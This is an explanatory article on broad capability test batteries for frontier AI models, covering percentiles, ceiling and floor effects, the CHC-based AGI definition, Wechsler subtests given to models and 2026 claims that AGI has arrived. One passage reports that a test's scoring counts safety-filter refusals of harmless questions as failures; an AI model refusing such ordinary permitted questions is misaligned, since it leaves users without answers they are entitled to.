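# Where frontier AI models fall short on broad tests of ability, and why

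## What broad capability tests are and what a low score can mean

A broad capability test gives an AI model many kinds of task and reports how well it does on each. The tasks may cover general knowledge, arithmetic, reading, memory, vision, hearing and speed, and the results often appear next to those of people who took the same test. Researchers call such a set of tests a battery, a term from clinical intelligence testing. Most AI benchmarks are narrower. A high score on a coding benchmark, for example, is little evidence that the model can read a chart. Researchers use broad tests to find out what frontier models (the most capable models available at a given date) can and cannot do.

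The results are often very uneven. In an extreme case, on November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture that bears on how often prime numbers occur. He found it while working with Claude, the company's AI model (Williams, 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Dozens of people had compiled the code, two separate tools had confirmed that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent checkers had accepted the proof.

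In the same month, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), an exam of very easy questions. One item shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The answer is four, and models from more than one company got it wrong. Miscounting accounted for 23% of all the wrong answers collected from 18 recent models. Errors were fairly rare overall. Claude Fable 5.2, from the same family as the model behind the proof, gave a wrong answer on about 6% of its tries. Even so, we wouldn't expect a mathematician who could produce that proof to have trouble with questions this easy.

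Williams raises the possibility that whatever solved the Riemann hypothesis does not carry over far beyond mathematics and coding, so a model could solve the hardest problems and still do badly at planning a wedding. Some of the simple errors may also have little to do with ability. Choosing between these explanations requires knowing what a test score consists of.

### How a battery turns answers into scores

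A test is made up of items, each a single question or task. Items that draw on the same ability form a domain, such as arithmetic or visual perception. In the simplest case, a model's domain score is the share of those items it gets right. The model's cognitive profile is the list of its domain scores, and researchers call a profile jagged when the scores are very uneven.

A raw score means little by itself. Forty correct answers out of 60 could be poor or outstanding, depending on how people do. Testers therefore give the same items to a reference sample of people, whose scores serve as norms. They then convert the model's raw score into a percentile, which is the percentage of the sample that the model outscored. A model that outscores 150 out of 200 people is at the 75th percentile.

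A model's percentile then depends heavily on who is in the human sample. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, ask for a demographically representative group of adults with at least an upper secondary education, working with the same instructions and tools as the models. In practice, samples can be very small. *GestaltBench* (2026), which tests whether models can combine local cues in an image into a whole, gave one 60-item form to three models and two people. The people averaged 67%, while GPT-5.5 scored 18%. The gap is wide, and the human average shows that people can solve most of the items. But with only two people for comparison, a model can be placed only at the 0th, 50th or 100th percentile.

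A test also separates systems only within a certain range of difficulty. When the items are too easy, scores bunch at the top, which is called a ceiling effect. This happened to MMLU, a popular test of academic knowledge, once models passed 90%. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and a large group of contributors responded with a harder test, Humanity's Last Exam, described in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). They tried every question on leading models first and rejected any that a model could answer, according to the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026). OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 2.7% when the exam came out in early 2025. This selection rule guarantees a low first score for the models used to screen the questions, however much they know about other things.

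The opposite problem is a floor effect, where a test is too hard to distinguish between the models that fail it. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) gave both OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) and GPT-5 (2025) zero for storing new long-term memories, so the scores cannot show whether GPT-5 came any closer to succeeding.

Some test batteries combine their results into a single number, usually a weighted sum. If *s* is the score in a domain, from 0 to 1, and *w* is that domain's weight, the total is the sum of *w* × *s* over all domains, with weights that add up to 100%. Hendrycks and colleagues gave ten abilities 10% each, which put GPT-5 at 57% of the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches the breadth and skill of a well-educated adult. A weighted sum lets strengths make up for weaknesses. With equal weights, a system that scores 1 in five domains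 and 0 in the other five gets 50%, and so does a system that scores 0.5 in all ten, although the two would fail at quite different jobs. Unequal weights could also reverse the ranking of two models even if their answers stayed the same. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), an analysis of rival definitions of AGI, classes the weights and the rule for combining them as choices that test makers are free to make and therefore ought to disclose.

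### Where the list of abilities comes from

Hendrycks and colleagues took their domains from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll (CHC) theory, named after three psychologists. The theory is based on factor analysis, a statistical method for finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well or badly. For example, if people who can repeat long strings of digits also tend to recall long lists of words, that suggests both tasks draw on one memory ability. John Carroll applied the method to more than 460 data sets.

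The resulting map has three levels. The top level is a general factor, a single dimension that accounts for much of the correlation between different tests. The second level contains broad abilities such as reasoning, short-term memory and visual processing, and the third contains more than 80 narrow ones, such as spatial scanning. The number of broad abilities varies with the version of the theory. *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026) gives a standard list of 16. Hendrycks and colleagues dropped six physical or sensory ones, including smell and touch, because they were scoring digital systems.

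CHC theory summarizes how people differ from one another in their abilities. A language model's abilities may not fall into the same groups, so a test maker who borrows its list of abilities has to check whether they do.

Interpreting a score requires checking the test's construct validity, the degree to which it measures the ability in its name. Burnell and colleagues give the example of a memory test about historical events. If the system can look the events up on the internet, a perfect score shows that it can search but doesn't measure its memory. Low scores can mislead in the same way. A mathematics test with long, convoluted wording may instead measure reading for anyone, human or machine, who can do the sums but can't follow the wording.

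### What reaches the model during a test

Some of the difference between scores comes from the setup. A multimodal model takes in images or sound as well as text. A text-only model could attempt the mug question only if someone described the picture, and a description that said which mugs were steaming would already contain most of the answer.

The context window is the text and images that a model can take into account at once. Suppose a tester presents a short story, then several books' worth of other material, and then asks about the story. If the story no longer fits in the window, the model will fail no matter how well it followed the plot.

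A model also runs inside a harness, the software that controls what the model sees, what it keeps from one step to the next and which tools it can use. One harness may let the model write and run a small program to count the words in a paragraph, while another accepts only a direct written answer, so the same model can get different scores. Burnell and colleagues compare crediting the model for such a difference to concluding that a person became more intelligent when given a calculator. They still recommend testing the whole system, including built-in tools, partly because companies often do not disclose how the components work and partly because a score for the model alone would not represent the product people use.

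### Five explanations of a low score

When a model scores low, at least one of the following is usually true:

1. The model lacks the ability.
2. The model has the ability but does not use it every time.
3. The test withholds something that the deployed system has, such as memory or tools.
4. An item, an answer key or a scoring rule is faulty.
5. The test measures something different in a machine than in a person.

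Several can hold at once, and a single score cannot separate them. Further observations sometimes can.

If a model lacks an ability, it should keep failing on repeated runs, with reworded items and under clearer instructions. In *GestaltBench*, more directed prompts helped the models detect the hidden targets, but they still had large difficulties on the hardest tasks. The form of the question therefore explains part of the gap, though probably not all of it. Comparing many models can also provide evidence. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), a test of intuitive judgements about images, sorted 8,573 failed first attempts by 24 models according to cause. It attributed 53% to visual perception, 41% to inference about things the picture only implies, and 5% to abstract reasoning. On tasks that five or more models failed, the median share of failures with the same cause was 80%, which is too consistent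 for random slips.

Even when a model fails an item repeatedly, the failure does not show why. In an example from *HumanSightBench* (2026), another test of visual perception, a person's head faced forward but their eyes pointed left. GPT-6 Astra answered in all three tries that the person was looking toward the observer. The researchers caution that a wrong answer on their test does not prove that perception was the cause. The model may have registered the eyes but given more weight to the head. Three tries is also a small sample, since a model that gets an item right 30% of the time will fail all three tries about a third of the time.

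Repeating the test more times solves this problem and also helps testers detect an ability that comes and goes. Pass@1 is the rate of success on one try, pass@k is the rate of success on at least one of k tries, and pass^k is the rate of success on all k. The gap between the last two can grow quickly as k increases. If a model has a 95% chance of success on each independent try, it is almost certain to succeed at least once in 16 tries, but it will succeed on all 16 only 44% of the time (0.95^16). Kelly and colleagues designed their exam to measure that gap. However, one success among many failures is weak evidence of ability when the item is easy to guess. Blind guessing among four options produces at least one right answer in four tries 68% of the time.

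Testers can check whether a test withholds something important by running the same model on the same items under different conditions, such as with and without a file for notes, or with a longer context window. If the score jumps, the earlier score reflected the setup at least as much as the model. But a tool can also raise the score by replacing the ability being tested, as internet search does in the history example. Which score matters depends on the purpose. A company buying software needs to know what the complete system can do, while a researcher looking for the source of an error will also want the result without the tool.

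Faulty items can be common even after people have tried the questions. Kelly and colleagues audited 251 groups of questions after at least three out of four people had solved the lead question in each, and threw out 115 groups for problems such as ambiguous wording or a wrong answer key. Someone who did not write an item should solve it, compare the result with the key and, if the key is wrong, regrade the models' answers. Items on which several strong models give the same answer, but not the one in the key, are a good place to start. Faulty items also make the evidence from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* harder to interpret, because a shared weakness and a bad item can both make many models fail in the same way.

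Scoring rules can also lower a score. When a provider's safety filter blocks a reply, Kelly and colleagues mark it as a failure, because they think models should not refuse harmless questions. That is fair from a user's point of view, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model can count.

A test item that works perfectly for people may still measure something else in a machine. Language models receive text as tokens, chunks that often span several letters, rather than as the individual letters a person sees. Burnell and colleagues cite trouble with spelling as a sign that converting text to tokens loses information. A spelling item that measures schooling in a child may therefore partly measure text encoding in a model. Timed items have a similar problem, because a system's response time depends on its hardware and network connection as well as on anything cognitive.

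Correlations between scores can help show whether tests measure the same ability in models as in people. In people, scores on different memory tests rise and fall together. If the same tests show no such pattern across a large number of models, they probably do not measure one common ability in models, and a low "memory" score has no clear meaning. When a test measures the same thing, on the same scale, in two groups, psychologists call this measurement invariance. Comparing which questions are hardest for people and for models gives weaker evidence. Kelly and colleagues found that models tended to do worst on the kinds of question that people answered most accurately. That could mean the questions call on different abilities in people and models, but it could equally mean that models are bad at some things people find easy, such as counting objects.

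### Why a score needs a date

A claim that AI models do poorly on a test is meaningless unless it specifies the model and the date. Kelly and colleagues wrote their questions between May and July 2026 and kept only those that at least one model of the time had got wrong. Eleven older models, included for reference, answered between 60% and 87% of the questions correctly on a single try. GPT-6.2 Astra reached 97.8% that November. Several test batteries on which the models of 2024 and 2025 scored very low are now nearly solved, but people still cite the old scores after the models that received them have gone out of use. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 2.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, whose questions the leading models of the time had already failed. That score is almost no evidence of what a model of late 2026 can do.

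## Scoring models on ten human abilities

Hendrycks and colleagues published their CHC-based battery in October 2025 to pin down the term "artificial general intelligence", because people kept changing the criteria for it as models mastered more tasks. A total score of 100% means AGI. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%. Newer models have since replaced both, but readers can use the published breakdown to trace most of the 43 points GPT-5 lost and ask whether it lost them because it lacked an ability or because of how the battery works.

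### Tasks instead of a fixed set of questions

Each of the ten broad abilities is worth 10 points and is divided into narrower abilities worth 1 to 6 points each. Under hearing, for example, transcribing speech is worth 4 points, the quality of the model's own voice 3, and rhythm, musical judgement and hearing the sounds within words 1 each. Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the ten equally because they did not know which abilities matter most in a machine. In people, tests of reasoning about new problems strongly predict results on other cognitive tests, which might justify giving that reasoning more weight, but the researchers saw no guarantee that this holds for AI.

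This battery describes tasks and gives a few examples of each, whereas most benchmarks are a fixed list of questions with an answer key. In the story recall task, for instance, the tester presents a new 3,000-word story with several characters and, two days' worth of experience later, asks about the plot, the characters' motives and the themes. Anyone can write such a story and run the test. Developers cannot train a model on questions that nobody has written yet, and testers can switch to better tests as they appear.

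The battery often sets a pass mark on a public test where a suitable one exists. A model needs more than 95% on GSM8K, a set of simple word problems, for full marks in arithmetic. A point in physics, chemistry or biology requires the top grade on the Advanced Placement exams, which American high school students take for college credit. Reaching the pass mark is not always enough, and the tester should also check that the model has not memorized the answers, for example by rephrasing the questions.

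However, much of the grading depends on judgement, such as whether a synthetic voice sounds natural or a conversation flows. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different graders may reach different totals, and they report no measure of how closely graders agree, so a difference of a point or two between models may not reflect a real difference in ability. An earlier version of the paper also gave GPT-5 the wrong total, 58%, because the summary table listed 5 points for working memory while the detailed table added up to 4. The project's website gives the corrected 57%.

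The paper reports no human total either, and many well-educated adults would fall short of 100%. The test of induction, the ability to work out a rule from examples, uses pattern puzzles called Raven's Progressive Matrices. A model gets no marks for scoring below the human median, half marks for scoring between the 50th and 90th percentiles, and full marks only for reaching the top tenth, so half of the people in the comparison group would score zero for induction. Another task asks for a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish, which no person can produce without tools. According to the paper, 100% stands for a highly proficient person who has mastered every area tested, which is more than a college degree implies. GPT-5 therefore falls 43 points short of a very demanding standard.

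*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* points out that a fixed list of abilities stops anyone from declaring success by picking only the abilities at which a model excels. The paper finds the definition less clear on whether a system qualifies if it performs only when someone prompts it.

### The scores of GPT-4 and GPT-5

| Ability | What the tasks cover | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) | Points GPT-5 lost |
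|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, social science, history, culture | 8 | 9 | 1 |
| Reading and writing | Letters and words, comprehension, essays, proofreading | 6 | 10 | 0 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic, algebra, geometry, probability, calculus | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning, other people's beliefs, changing rules | 0 | 7 | 3 |
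| Working memory | Holding and changing text, sounds and images during a task | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Long-term memory storage | Keeping new information for a later session | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Producing ideas quickly, and recalling facts without inventing any | 4 | 4 | 6 |
| Visual processing | Perceiving, generating, reasoning about and searching images | 0 | 4 | 6 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, voice, rhythm, music | 0 | 6 | 4 |
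| Speed | Ten simple tasks against the clock | 3 | 3 | 7 |
| **Total** | | **27** | **57** | **43** |

GPT-5 scored 30 points higher than GPT-4. Twelve of those points came from handling images and sound, which the version of GPT-4 in this comparison could not do. Most of the rest came from reasoning, mathematics, and reading and writing. GPT-4 had trouble with individual letters, partly because it received text as tokens, and its small context window kept it from reading long documents.

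### Images, sound and the clock

Images and sound also account for the largest share of the 43 points GPT-5 lost. It lost six points for visual processing, four for auditory processing and six for working memory with anything other than text, a total of 16. It got full marks for working memory with text alone.

The visual score was based on coarse rules. A model gets two of the four points for perception if it masters at least one of five tasks, such as captioning images or noticing that something in a video is physically impossible, and the other two only if it masters all five. GPT-5 got two points, so it could have mastered anywhere from one to four tasks. To get the two points for visual reasoning, a model has to score above 80% on each of five benchmarks, which test spatial skills, mental folding, charts, robot-style judgements about movement, and reading clocks. A model that failed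 only the clock benchmark would get zero, just like one that failed all five. GPT-5's zero is therefore good evidence that it had at least one weakness in visual reasoning, but not of how many it had or how large they were.

On the hearing tests, GPT-5 earned all four points for transcription, where the pass marks were human error rates of 5.83% of words in clear recordings and 12.69% in harder ones. It lost one point each for rhythm, musical judgement, telling apart the sounds within words, and its voice. The musical tasks need no training in music. In one, the model hears two piano notes and has to say which is higher.

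Some of the working memory tasks also test other abilities. A system must produce sound to repeat a sentence in a deeper voice, and edit images to remove a bird from a photograph without changing anything else. Another task is to answer questions about a film up to three hours long, and a system that can't take in the whole film automatically scores zero. A product might pass that task once its developer raises the limit on video length, even if the model remembers what it has seen no better than before.

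Poor vision can also lower a model's scores for abilities other than vision. Half the marks for induction depend on puzzles shown as pictures. Popular culture includes recognizing someone in a photograph, the retrieval tasks include naming objects in a slideshow, and several speed tasks use images. The 16 points are therefore a minimum estimate of what GPT-5 loses because of its weaknesses with images and sound. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that their ten abilities depend on one another. Treating the ten scores as separate findings would count some weaknesses more than once.

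GPT-5 lost another seven points on speed. Each of the ten tasks is worth one point, which a model earns by matching the average well-educated adult. Both models earned points only for reading, writing and basic arithmetic. Many of the other tasks are trivial without a time limit, such as saying whether 5.11 or 5.9 is larger, or saying "hello" as soon as the system has read the instruction. Any time the model spends reasoning before it answers counts against it, and GPT-5 was slow with images and sound. Faster hardware, or a setting with less reasoning, could recover some of the lost points without giving the model any new ability. These points are therefore the weakest evidence in the battery that GPT-5 lacked an ability, although the delays would matter to anyone holding a live conversation with it.

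### Invented facts, hidden rules and popular culture

GPT-5 lost six points on retrieving what it had learned in training. Four of them depend on hallucination, or stating invented facts. A model earns all four if it gives false answers to less than 5% of the questions in SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with internet search switched off. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both got zero of the four. Since there is no partial credit, this is another floor effect, and the two could have had very different error rates. But both clearly have a real weakness, because a model that makes up an answer has failed to detect a gap in its knowledge.

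GPT-5 lost the other two points on fluency, which is tested with tasks such as listing uses for a pencil in 60 seconds. There are six kinds of fluency task, and the published scores do not show which two GPT-5 failed. One involves naming pictures quickly and another involves drawing designs, so these two points may belong with the visual losses.

In reasoning, GPT-5 lost two of the four points for induction and the single point for adaptation. The adaptation test is the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the player sorts cards by a hidden rule and learns only whether each choice was right. The rule then changes without warning. To pass, a model has to make fewer than 15 errors in total. In general knowledge, GPT-5 lost only the point for culture, which covers current affairs and popular culture.

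### The zero for long-term memory

The remaining ten points are for storing new memories. The tasks resemble what people ask of a colleague. A tester teaches the system an invented cipher, tells it always to use the Oxford comma, introduces several fictional people or shows it a film, and later checks what it has retained. The check must take place in a new session, so that the original material is no longer in the context window, and with external tools such as internet search switched off. Most tasks put 48 hours' worth of other experience between learning and recall, and some put a week's worth. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both failed every category of memory task.

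The zero may reflect a missing ability rather than a hard test, since GPT-5 handled short lists and sequences well enough within one session. Training fixes a language model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, and ordinary conversation doesn't change them. The model by itself therefore keeps nothing from a session after it ends. If a user mentioned a phone number on Monday and nothing in Thursday's session contains it, the model can't recover it by reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues compare this to amnesia.

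Alternatively, the rule may exclude the method products use for memory. A chatbot can save notes about a user, or search earlier conversations, and place what it finds in the context window of a new session, which looks like memory to the user. It is unclear whether the rule allows this, because the instructions give internet search as an example of a forbidden tool but do not mention a product's own notes. If testers allowed notes, the score could change a great deal. Six of the ten points are for remembering things that a system could mostly save as text: a user's preferences, a procedure, the plot of a story, past conversations, short passages and lists. The other four involve faces, voices, films and diagrams, for which the system would have to save images and sound.

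Comparing models with humans doesn't clearly support the strict rule either. To pass one task, a model must recall at least 90% of a list of 10 to 20 words after two days' worth of experience, with few wrong additions. Many well-educated adults would fail this task unless they had written the list down.

Hendrycks and colleagues anticipate and reject this defence. They use the term "capability contortions" for cases in which a strength in one area is used to make up for a weakness in another, and they give two examples. The first is using very long context windows in place of lasting memory, as when a programmer loads an entire codebase into the window at the start of every session. They argue that this is expensive, can overload the model's attention, and fails on work that builds up context over days or weeks.

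Their second example is search, which reduces a system's false statements but leaves the model's recall of its own knowledge as unreliable as before. Search also hides the fact that the system has no store of experience that it keeps updating. They think a database of private documents does not solve this problem, because retrieving a record is different from having learned from an experience. They suggest a component that would keep adjusting the model's weights in response to new experience.

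The objection about cost and scale is an empirical claim about the systems of 2025, and better engineering could overturn it. The objection about learning is more fundamental. Someone who has worked in an office for a month has picked up habits and judgement that their notes do not contain. But most of the battery's memory tasks only require recalling a name, a plot or a list, which good notes could supply. If testers allow notes, a system could pass without any lasting learning. If they forbid notes, a model with fixed weights has to fail, which an engineer could have predicted from its design.

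The battery allows internet search for questions about current affairs, such as who is president, and counts the answers as general knowledge. It could easily include a similar exception for saved notes. The published results do not compare scores with and without notes, which would have helped to separate the two readings. The zero is strong evidence that GPT-5 did not learn from being used, but weak evidence about how well a product with saved notes would serve a returning user, and even weaker evidence about the products of late 2026.

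### How the total depends on the arithmetic

If memory storage is left out because of the dispute over the rule, GPT-5 has 57 of the remaining 90 points, or 63%. If it counts double, GPT-5 has 57 of 110, or 52%. Either change moves the total by only five or six percentage points, while a different method of combining the scores moves it much further.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects to the way an ordinary average, like any weighted sum, lets strengths offset weaknesses. In people, Fourati argues, abilities depend on one another, and in engineered systems the weakest part often limits the whole. His alternative uses a family of averages that punish low scores more or less severely. With ten domain scores *s*, each from 0 to 1, the average for a given setting *p* is:

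M(p) = ((s₁^p + s₂^p + … + s₁₀^p) / 10)^(1/p)

When *p* is 1, this is the ordinary average. As *p* falls, low scores count for more. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, so Fourati uses the geometric mean there. For ten scores, that is the tenth root of their product. At *p* = −1 the formula gives the harmonic mean, which gives low scores more weight than any other average he uses. For a system that scores 100% in one domain and 25% in another, *p* values of 1, 0 and −1 give 62.5%, 50% and 40%.

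Instead of choosing one setting, Fourati averages the results over all values of *p* from −1 to 1:

Coherence score = ½ ∫ M(p) dp, from p = −1 to p = 1

A zero would make some of these averages impossible to calculate, so he replaces it with one millionth. For GPT-5, the averages fall from 58% at *p* = 1 to 50% at *p* = 0.5, 16% at *p* = 0, and about 0% at *p* = −0.5 and *p* = −1. GPT-5's overall coherence score is 24%, compared with 7% for GPT-4. He uses the uncorrected total of 58%, but the one-point error makes little difference.

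Almost all of the gap between 58% and 24% comes from the zero for memory. Fourati replaces the zero with one millionth to keep the calculation from breaking down. The harmonic mean uses reciprocals, and the reciprocal of one millionth is a million, which far outweighs those of the other nine scores. If GPT-5 had scored one point out of ten for memory, its ordinary total would have risen from 58% to 59%, but its coherence score from 24% to about 49%. Replacing the zero with 1% instead of one millionth gives a coherence score of about 36% for the same test results. The 24% therefore depends heavily on both the strict memory rule and Fourati's choice of constant.

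Fourati supports the lower figure with results from other benchmarks. GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18%, depending on the version, on ARC-AGI-2, a hard test of abstract puzzles. GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a difficult set of reasoning tasks. Those results are closer to 24% and 7% than to 58% and 27%. But percentages from unrelated tests aren't on the same scale, and harder or easier puzzles would have given a different match. With only two models and two benchmarks, the resemblance is little more than coincidence.

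His more general point still holds, and Hendrycks and colleagues largely agree with it. They warn that a system could score 90% overall but zero on long-term memory, and be badly impaired as a result, so they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total. How much a weakness matters also depends on the work. Lacking long-term memory is a problem for managing a project but not for translating a single letter. Hendrycks and colleagues do not offer their total as a forecast of which jobs AI can take over. *When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) likewise argues that CHC-based scores can accurately describe how a system did on a set of tasks, but that using them to predict anything else requires separate evidence from new cases.

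### Newer models and the claim that AGI has arrived

When Hendrycks and colleagues published the battery, they thought a model was unlikely to reach a total of 100% within a year. They do not appear to have published a total for any model after GPT-5. On August 19, 2026, their website still showed only GPT-4 and GPT-5.

Two weeks later, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model qualified as AGI (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*). Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, soon agreed. Both men have a commercial interest in the claim. OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 of Nvidia's processors (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). It was Huang's second such announcement of the year (TechSpot, *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's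 selling GPUs*). The first time, he had pointed to the popularity of AI agents.

Neither statement came with a definition, a test or a threshold. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) therefore compared Astra's published results with the tests that researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It found that Astra did well in several areas, scoring 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath (a set of advanced mathematics problems), 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, and 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam with tools.

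GPT-5's zero on the adaptation task is no longer a fair guide to how well frontier models adapt to unstated rules. Hendrycks and colleagues list ARC-AGI-3 as related to that task. In ARC-AGI-3, a system explores unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions and has to work out the goal and the rules. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that retained its reasoning between requests, and it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. These results don't show that Astra would pass the card-sorting test.

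The AGI Society found that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on several of the proposed dimensions of general intelligence. For the imitation game, Alan Turing's 1950 test of humanlike conversation, it could cite only evidence from earlier GPT models. It lists evaluations of Astra in reasoning, computer use, browsing, software engineering, cybersecurity, science and professional work. It lists none in hearing or memory across sessions, where GPT-5 lost at least 14 points in total.

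Gary Marcus, a critic of AI companies' claims who co-wrote *A Definition of AGI*, answered Huang with a different test. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed ten very different tasks and said that success on at least eight would be strong evidence of generality. Both this test and the ten-ability battery set a threshold before the results come in, which neither Brockman nor Huang had done.

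The AGI Society also warns against adding up the achievements of different systems. Within days of the two statements, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes existence and smoothness problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. According to OpenAI, a more capable internal model generated the proof, and Astra then helped to formalize and verify it. The proof was still subject to independent scrutiny when the AGI Society published its comparison on September 10. Even if the proof is correct, Astra's profile should not include credit for finding it. Testers also can't infer Astra's missing scores from its best results. GPT-5, for example, got full marks for mathematics and zero for long-term memory.

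## Giving models the intelligence and neuropsychological tests used on people

Hendrycks and colleagues took their list of abilities from psychology but chose the tasks themselves. Other researchers give models the tests that psychologists use in clinics and laboratories. Those tests come with fixed instructions, scoring rules and results from people, which provide a basis for comparing models with people. But psychologists designed them for a person who sees or hears each item briefly and then works from memory. A language model usually takes them under different conditions, which changes what some of the scores mean.

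### Strong on words, weak on pictures

The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale is the most widely used test of adult intelligence. *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models* (Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues, May 2026) reported how six models did on the test's fourth edition. The models date from 2024, and their verbal scores are identical to those in *The Cognitive Capabilities of Generative AI* (Galatzer-Levy, Munday and colleagues, 2024).

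The researchers turned 11 of the scale's 15 subtests into prompts. Four cover verbal comprehension, such as defining words and explaining how two things are alike. Three cover working memory, such as repeating digits and solving word problems without paper. The other four cover perceptual reasoning, such as completing a visual pattern or finding what is missing from a picture. The researchers dropped Block Design, in which people rebuild a pattern with real blocks, because it requires hands. They also dropped the three timed subtests of processing speed because they saw no way to give them to a model and still use the human norms. A full-scale IQ requires the speed scores, so this study can't support any claim about a model's overall IQ.

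The prompts kept most of the manual's wording, including phrases such as "Listen", which led some models to reply that they could not hear. Two clinical psychologists scored the answers and settled unclear cases together. They then looked up each model's percentile among people aged 25 to 29.

| Model | Verbal comprehension | Working memory | Perceptual reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 99 | above 99.9 | below 0.1 |
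| GPT-4o | 99.7 | above 99.9 | 0.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 82 | 99.5 | below 0.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 99.7 | 99.9 | below 0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 99 | above 99.9 | below 0.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.9 | 99.9 | 10 |

Eleven of the twelve scores for verbal comprehension and working memory were at the 99th percentile or higher. In perceptual reasoning, every model except Claude 3.5 Sonnet was below the 1st percentile. Scores at both ends of the scale are too close together to rank the models. All six got the highest possible score for repeating digits and were at the 0.1 percentile for spotting what was missing from a picture.

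Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 10th percentile is an average of very different results. It reached the 50th percentile on Figure Weights, where the test taker works out which shapes would balance a scale, the 25th on visual patterns, and the 0.4th on Visual Puzzles, which requires fitting pieces together mentally. A model could fail any of these tests by misreading the picture or by reasoning badly about it, and the percentile does not show which happened. Later models did much better on similar picture puzzles in the same paper's AIQ Benchmark, so the percentile does not describe current models.

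### Repeating digits that are still in view

The working memory percentiles have a different problem, which is that a language model can do a digit-span test by copying. When people take the test, they get the digits one at a time and have to reproduce the sequence from memory. The sequences grow longer until the person fails, usually at around seven digits, give or take two, according to *Simulating Human Memory with Language Models* (2026). A language model receives the whole sequence as text, which stays in its context window while it writes the answer. A person who could read the digits off a card would also do very well, but the test would no longer measure their memory.

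*Strong Memory, Weak Control* (2025) tested models on lists of 7 to 50 digits, and all the models repeated even the longest almost perfectly. People average seven digits forwards and five backwards. The smaller models had more trouble repeating the digits backwards, and their accuracy fell after 15 to 20 digits. The backward test therefore measures how reliably a model can rearrange a long text, but not how well it can remember something that is no longer available to it.

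Galatzer-Levy and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that access to the full context gave models an advantage on some of the converted tests. Two of the three Wechsler memory subtests also require more than copying, since one involves arithmetic and the other involves sorting a mixed string of letters and numbers. A score at the 99.9th percentile is reasonable evidence that a model can process short texts in its context, but not that its memory is better than almost everyone's.

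Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, tried to test memory without leaving the answer where the model could read it. They asked a model to think of a number from 1 to 10 without revealing it, and then asked whether it was one particular number. They ran this 200 times for each of the ten numbers, starting afresh each time. If the model picks a number and sticks to it, the ten rates of answering "yes" should add up to 1. For 11 of 17 models, all from 2024 and 2025, the rates added up to less than 0.05 because those models almost always answered "no".

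A total near 1 doesn't prove that a model had a number in mind either. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.085 with ten numbers to choose from, but 2.18 with three and 0.08 with twenty. The failures and this erratic pattern suggest that the models were estimating how likely a "yes" was instead of consulting a choice they had already made. A model could easily pass by writing its number down in private reasoning, as long as the harness kept that reasoning for the next question. The weakness would then make little difference in practice.

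### Accuracy and resemblance to people

Three sets of tests from 2026 draw on a wider range of psychological experiments. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, March 2026) gave three clinical tests to ten multimodal models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, July 2026) gave text versions of 13 experiments to 54 models from 23 families, all open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them. Its human results came from the study behind each experiment. *S1CogBench* (Hou, November 2026) covered 24 tasks but tested mostly small models that pick from a list of options in a single step.

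Some scores from these tests measure how well a model does a task, and others measure how closely it behaves like people. A model can do well on the first kind and poorly on the second. In CogBattery's word-learning test, people hear the same 16 words five times. They recall about 7 words after the first round and about 1.5 more after each further round. The models recalled 13.5 words in the first round and did not improve after that, again because the list stayed in view.

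*S1CogBench* contains a similar case. In one of its tasks, people learn by trial and error which of three responses goes with each item, and their accuracy is 12.7 percentage points lower when they have to learn six items at once than when they have to learn two. Nox, a small decision model, was right more often than people were (86% of the time against 80%), but its accuracy fell by only 4.8 points. Hou also simulated a learner that was given the same histories and forgot nothing, and its accuracy did not fall at all. So Nox differs from people partly because it forgets less.

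*S1CogBench* also measures resemblance more directly. The tester shows the model what a person saw and did up to a certain point, and the model assigns a probability *p* to each option the person could choose next. Its score is the average of −log *p* for the options that people actually chose:

Prediction score = −(1/N) × Σ log *p*(the person's actual choice)

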